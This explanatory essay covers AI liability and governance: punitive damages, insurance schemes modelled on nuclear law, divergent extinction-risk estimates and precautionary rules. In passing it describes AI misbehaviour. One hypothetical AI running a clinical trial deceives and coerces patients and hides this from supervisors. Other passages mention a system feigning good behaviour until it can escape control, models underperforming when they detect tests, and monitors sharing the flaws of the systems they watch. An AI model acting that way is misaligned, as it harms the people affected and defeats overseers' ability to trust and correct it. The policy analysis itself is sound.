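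### Charging for the near miss

In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) proposes that courts use punitive damages, which are awarded on top of compensation, to make AI developers pay for the risk of a catastrophe before one happens. Courts would award these damages when an AI system causes a harm its developer can pay for and the case shows that the system could have caused a catastrophe.

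In his example, an AI system runs a clinical trial for a dangerous drug. It can't recruit enough patients honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into joining and hides this from its supervisors. The drug injures 100 participants. A jury finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2 percent chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe.

- Compensation: 100 × $100,000 = $10 million
- Expected catastrophic loss: 0.2% × $1 trillion = $2 billion
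- Punitive damages for each patient: $2 billion ÷ 100 = $20 million

If system B has smaller, related accidents once every two years on average, each case would have to carry $20 million in punitive damages to make the developer pay for the yearly expected loss of $10 million. The $3 million safeguard that halves the risk would then be worth buying, because it would also halve the awards and save the developer $5 million a year.

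Weil gives a general formula in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* (Weil, 2024). A claimant's punitive damages would be N × (CP ÷ CT) × (EP ÷ EA), where:

- N is the expected harm that would be too large to compensate
- CP is the claimant's own compensation
- CT is the total compensable harm that the system could be expected to cause
- EP measures how far precautions against the claimant's kind of injury also reduce the catastrophic risk
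- EA is the average of that measure across all compensable injuries

If each of B's smaller accidents injures one person, who receives $1 million, CT is $500,000 a year. When EP equals EA, the formula gives $10 million × 2 = $20 million. But if precautions that halve a certain kind of injury cut the catastrophic risk by only 10 percent, EP for that injury is 0.2. If the average, EA, is 1, the award falls to $4 million.

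This last factor deals with developers who might cheat by preventing the small, embarrassing accidents without making the disaster any less likely. In an online reply under *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* (Weil), Weil accepts that his proposal could encourage this and says the formula must therefore put heavy weight on the link between the two risks. That link would be very hard to measure, since nobody has observed the catastrophe.

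The $2 billion award in the clinical trial example is right only if such a lawsuit was certain to happen. If there was an even chance that nothing would come to light, the developer would expect to pay just $1 billion, so the award should be $4 billion. The formula allows for this because CT is the *expected* harm, but Weil also suggests that courts could instead count the harm a system has actually done, which would make developers pay too little.

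### Obstacles in American law

American courts normally award punitive damages only for malicious or reckless conduct, so a developer that was merely careless would not pay them. Weil says courts have the power to drop this requirement, but that this is a lot to ask because they couldn't do it for AI alone. He also finds no precedent for calculating punitive damages from disasters that didn't happen.

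The closest precedent is probably *TXO v. Alliance* (1993). The US Supreme Court upheld $10 million in punitive damages for a $19,000 loss, and several justices pointed to the far greater loss that the defendant's scheme could have caused. But the defendant had acted in bad faith. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Court said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would satisfy the Constitution, and the awards in the clinical trial example are 200 times the compensation.

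Weil thinks legislation is the more likely route. Legislators could also tell developers about the rule before the first accident, which judges can't do. But a state legislature can't override the constitutional limit, so even a well-drafted statute might fail in the most important cases.

The awards must also be small enough to collect. Weil explains in *Your AI Breaks It?* that if there are 1,000 near misses for every catastrophe, courts could cover a harm 1,000 times larger than the most a company could insure. With only 10 near misses, they could cover a harm 10 times larger. System B has about 50,000 near misses per disaster, so the awards are manageable. If it had only five, each award would have to be $200 billion, twice what the developer could pay.

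Extinction risk is even harder to handle through punitive damages. At $10 million per life, roughly the value American regulators use, 8 billion lives are worth $80,000 trillion. A developer would therefore owe $80 billion in punitive damages for a 1 in 1 million chance of extinction and $800 billion for a 1 in 100,000 chance. These sums could again exceed what the developer can pay, which is the judgment-proof problem.

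The most dangerous AI systems may also give the least warning. A system that had a long-term goal of escaping human control might behave perfectly until it could succeed. Weil acknowledges this and says that if near misses turn out to be rare, governments may need to approve AI systems in advance, as they do medicines.

### Should liability come first?

Weil was replying to *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (2024), in which van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung give tort law an "important, albeit subsidiary, role". They would probably pick regulation if they had to choose between the two. They point out that judges sometimes limit liability for enormous losses because they consider full liability unfair, and that courts can take years to settle a new legal question.

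They also worry that under liability, the company that most underestimates the danger will release its model first. Suppose five developers are considering similar models, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a disaster, but their estimates of that chance range from 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. The company with the lowest estimate expects to pay the least in damages, so it releases first. A safety rule would apply to that company regardless of its estimate.

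Weil answers that regulators have to estimate the same risks earlier, whereas a jury decides after the system has failed and can see how it failed. Hindsight helps jurors less than this suggests, because his formula requires them to estimate the risk as a reasonable developer would have seen it before release, without raising the figure because an accident happened.

His better argument is that liability encourages safety research. Nobody yet knows how to make very capable AI reliably safe, and officials can mostly require only precautions that already exist. A developer has a reason to invent better ones as long as it believes it will have to pay for every harm it causes.

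To deal with overconfident developers, Weil would require more liability insurance for models with more dangerous abilities. A developer couldn't deploy a model unless an insurer agreed to cover it or investors put up enough money instead. Weil admits that this is partly regulation. The insurer would in effect become a licensing authority, so he and his opponents agree more than they appear to. Both want someone other than the developer to judge a model before release, though Weil prefers that this be a company that would lose money if it were wrong.

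Ramakrishnan has since moved further towards regulation. In September 2024 he wrote in the *Wall Street Journal* that detailed safety rules might be premature because highly dangerous capabilities hadn't yet emerged. He now says they are emerging.

### Insurance and the nuclear precedent

If an insurer charged system B's developer exactly the expected loss, the premium would be $10 million a year, which a company worth $100 billion could easily afford. But the insurer would need $1 trillion on the day of the disaster. Car insurers can pay claims because only a small, predictable share of drivers crash each year, but there aren't thousands of system Bs to share the cost. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that insurers usually cap what they will pay, and may find risks this uncertain impossible to insure.

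The United States faced a similar problem with nuclear power. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*, the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 encouraged private investment by capping what a plant's owner could owe after an accident. The money now comes in layers:

1. The owner buys $500 million of private insurance for each reactor site.
2. If that runs out, the owners of all the reactors in the scheme share the cost, up to about $158 million per reactor. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *nuclear insurance* page counts 95 reactors, which makes about $15 billion.
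3. If a court finds that this may not be enough, each owner can owe up to 5 percent more, or about $7.9 million per reactor. The total is then just over $16 billion.
4. Beyond that, Congress has to decide whether to provide more relief.

The Congressional Research Service (2025) describes the second layer as the industry insuring itself. This layer gives each owner a financial interest in the safety of the other owners' reactors.

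*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) recommends a similar structure for AI, in which the government would absorb the largest losses and could demand better security and more transparency in return. It describes the government as the third layer of the nuclear scheme, but Congress has promised only to consider further help, and no accident has tested that promise. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, insurers paid about $71 million, which the first layer easily covered. The Fukushima disaster in Japan has cost well over $100 billion, several times the whole American fund.

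Weil objects that a cap suits a law meant to compensate victims, not one meant to prevent disasters. He argues that society can relieve reactor owners of the largest losses because regulators know how to make reactors very safe, but that regulators don't know how to do the same for frontier AI. A $16 billion cap would cut the expected liability of system B's developer from $1 million to $160,000 a year, so he is right that the nuclear cap would be a poor model for prevention.

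Other parts of the model are more useful. In *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, Trout (2024) expects insurers to study the risks and press for safer designs, though he doesn't think they can fully replace regulators. In *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024), he considers having the government act as insurer of last resort and charge for the risk it takes on. Under this scheme, System B's developer would pay $9 million a year for the part of the expected loss it can't cover itself. Halving the risk with the $3 million safeguard would cut the fee to $4.5 million, saving more than the safeguard costs.

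A fee encourages safety only if it varies with the danger. In the early nuclear scheme, officials set the fee by multiplying a reactor's maximum power by a fixed number, so an owner couldn't reduce it by making the reactor safer. Charging AI developers by computing power would repeat this mistake.

Friedman prefers to make the industry pay. If a frontier developer caused a disaster and ran out of money, the other developers would have to cover the rest. If five companies could each pay $100 billion, victims of system B's disaster would collect $500 billion instead of $100 billion. Each company would have a reason to watch its rivals and share safety tools with them, but it could also go bankrupt because of a rival's mistake that it had no power to prevent. Friedman would give riskier companies larger shares of the bill, but suggests estimating risk from figures such as computing power and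 AI revenue, which mostly reflect a company's size.

*Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) predicts disputes over what counts as an AI incident that insurance should cover. Coverage is easier to determine for a radiation leak than for a cyberattack that an AI model may have aided.

### A probability nobody can check

A regulator could order system B's developer to install the $3 million safeguard, but it would need reason to believe the danger was real. If the yearly chance of disaster is 1 in 100 instead of 1 in 100,000, the expected loss rises from $10 million to $10 billion. A few years without a disaster wouldn't show which probability is right.

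Published estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction differ almost as widely as those two figures do. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, forecasters with strong records gave much lower estimates than AI experts did, and months of discussion barely narrowed the gap. Friedman cites a 2023 survey of more than 2,500 AI experts and figures from Anthropic's Dario Amodei and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton.

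| Who gave the estimate | Chance of extinction from AI |
|---|---|
| Skilled forecasters, 2022 | 0.38% by 2100 (median) |
| AI experts in the same tournament | 3% by 2100 (median) |
| AI experts surveyed in 2023 | 5% (median), with a tenth of them at 25% or more |
| Dario Amodei | 10–25% |
| Geoffrey Hinton | More than 50% |

The highest estimate is more than 130 times the lowest, partly because the questions covered different periods and didn't all describe the same outcome. None of the answers is an estimate of how much danger one particular model would add, which is the figure a regulator needs.

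A regulator can sometimes avoid choosing an exact figure. Suppose a better safeguard would also halve system B's risk but costs $50 million a year. It is worth buying if the yearly chance of disaster is above 1 in 10,000, so officials only have to decide whether the chance is above or below that threshold. This helps when all the plausible estimates fall on the same side, but here they range from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 100, so some fall on each side.

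### Rules for deciding anyway

The standard rule is to average the estimates, weighted by how likely each is to be right, and use the result to calculate the expected loss. Suppose an official is 99 percent sure that system B's yearly risk is 1 in 100,000 but gives a 1 percent chance that the pessimist's estimate of 1 in 100 is right. The average is about 1 in 9,100, and the expected loss rises from $10 million to about $110 million. The pessimist's estimate accounts for more than nine-tenths of that loss, so a small change in the official's confidence in it can change the policy.

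The economist Martin Weitzman showed in 2009, in work on climate change, that extreme losses can overwhelm such calculations altogether. The trouble arises when the probability of ever larger losses shrinks more slowly than the losses grow, which statisticians call a fat tail. Suppose that each time system B's possible loss becomes ten times larger, it becomes only five times less likely:

- $1 trillion at 1 in 100,000: $10 million a year
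- $10 trillion at 1 in 500,000: $20 million a year
- $100 trillion at 1 in 2.5 million: $40 million a year

Each step adds twice as much as the one before. If the list had no end, the expected loss would be infinite. In practice an analyst has to stop somewhere, and the answer depends largely on where. Another economist, William Nordhaus, replied that Weitzman's infinite result depends on special assumptions. Weitzman's argument is still a good reason not to leave out the worst cases just because they are rare. But a regulator can't use it to decide how much to spend on them, or how to choose between spending on AI and on engineered viruses, which may also have a fat tail.

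A strict precautionary rule avoids the calculation by putting safety first. If system B's developer had to prove from experience that the yearly risk was no more than 1 in 100,000, it would need about 300,000 years without a disaster, so the rule would amount to a ban. Kolt (2024) objects in *Algorithmic Black Swans* that such a rule ignores what people lose when they can't use a technology, and that restrictions can backfire. Some pandemic lockdowns, for example, reduced access to health care.

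Arbel, Tokson and Lin, in *Systemic Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, defend a milder form of precaution. They think the possibility of catastrophe justifies more oversight than existed when they wrote, though they don't want to ban AI research. They argue that uncertainty alone doesn't favour leaving AI unregulated, because its future benefits are speculative too, not just the dangers that opponents of regulation often call speculative.

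They and Kolt both draw on the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who has examined maximin, the rule of choosing the policy whose worst outcome is least bad. Suppose that releasing system B now could cost $1 trillion at worst, while waiting a year for more tests could cost at most $20 billion in lost benefits. Maximin favours waiting, even if the chance of disaster is 1 in 100 billion, which is why Sunstein rejects it for most decisions. He reserves it for cases where nobody can assign a probability to a possible catastrophe.

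Even then, the answer can depend on which catastrophes people imagine. If system B might have helped to stop a pandemic that would cost $2 trillion, waiting has the worse possible outcome, so maximin favours release. Kolt accepts that neither acting nor waiting is safe by default. Maximin works best when only one choice could end in catastrophe, for example when the other choice is a short delay for testing.

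The capability thresholds in frontier developers' safety frameworks offer another way to decide, without estimating how many people will try to make a nerve agent. But tests can miss dangerous capabilities. A model that fails a task in all 20 attempts could still have a true success rate of almost 14 percent, and a model might perform below its ability if it detects signs of a test. Whoever sets a threshold is also judging that models just below it are safe enough, which is a judgement about risk even without a stated probability. Still, an outside evaluator can repeat a test and dispute the result, which isn't possible with Hinton's 50 percent or the forecasters' 0.38 percent.

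### Kolt's proposals for black swans

Nassim Taleb popularised the term "black swan" for an extreme event that people fail to predict and later find easy to explain. Kolt argues that AI could cause such events, and that lawmakers were concentrating on more immediate harms. He proposes five principles:

- Try to anticipate and reduce large-scale harm.
- Use several kinds of regulation that are unlikely to fail for the same reason.
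- Choose methods that still work when there are many more AI systems.
- Keep trying new rules and measuring how well they work.
- Give more weight to the worst outcomes when comparing costs and benefits.

The second principle is the most useful for a danger nobody can measure. If two safeguards each fail one time in ten, and for unrelated reasons, both fail together only one time in a hundred, but if the same flaw breaks both, the second adds nothing. Kolt would therefore put duties on chip makers and cloud companies as well as AI developers, and have several regulators, or competing private auditors, check their work. The frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois all rely mainly on a safety framework that the developer writes itself, so by this standard they provide less protection than three independent safeguards would.

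Kolt's third principle can conflict with his second. He points out that governments can't hire enough people to watch every important AI decision, and he expects regulators to need AI for the job. But an AI monitor may share the weaknesses of the system it watches, especially if the same company built both. For example, when Anthropic searched its records for break-ins by its models, it had its own model, Claude, do much of the reading.

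As an example of experimenting, Kolt describes a scheme that pays people to find dangerous flaws in AI systems. Officials would offer different rewards to different groups and compare the results. They would then secretly plant flaws in several systems to see whether anyone found them. This would test the policy much better than most laws are tested, though officials can plant only the kinds of flaw they already know about.

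The last principle is sensible, but Kolt doesn't say how much extra weight the worst outcomes should get. If a regulator gave losses above $100 billion ten times their normal weight, system B's expected loss would rise from $10 million to $100 million a year, and the $50 million safeguard would just break even. If the regulator gave them nine times their normal weight, it would reject the safeguard.

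Kolt was writing before the EU finished its AI Act. The final version's rules on systemic risk fill part of the gap he identified.

### Naming a catastrophe in advance

Listing specific harms can sometimes make it unnecessary to argue about their probability. In November 2024 the American and Chinese presidents affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, without having to agree on how likely an AI system was to start a war. A legislature could similarly forbid companies to let AI agents order dangerous viruses from a laboratory without a person's approval. An inspector could check whether a company obeyed without estimating how many terrorists might seek such viruses.

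But legislators can list only causes that somebody has already imagined. Kolt mentions AI systems that manage farming and cause massive crop failures. If such a system did what its owners asked and stayed under their control but still caused a famine, the famine would probably not fall under any of the causes listed in the three state laws, however many people died.

Arbel and colleagues want general regulation of AI partly for this reason. If developers needed approval for new systems, officials could stop one that worried them even if no statute described the danger. They would still need grounds for refusing, such as the number of farms that depended on the system or the lack of any way to switch it off quickly. A regulator could assess these factors without predicting the famine, and could apply the same criteria to systems that nobody has invented yet.
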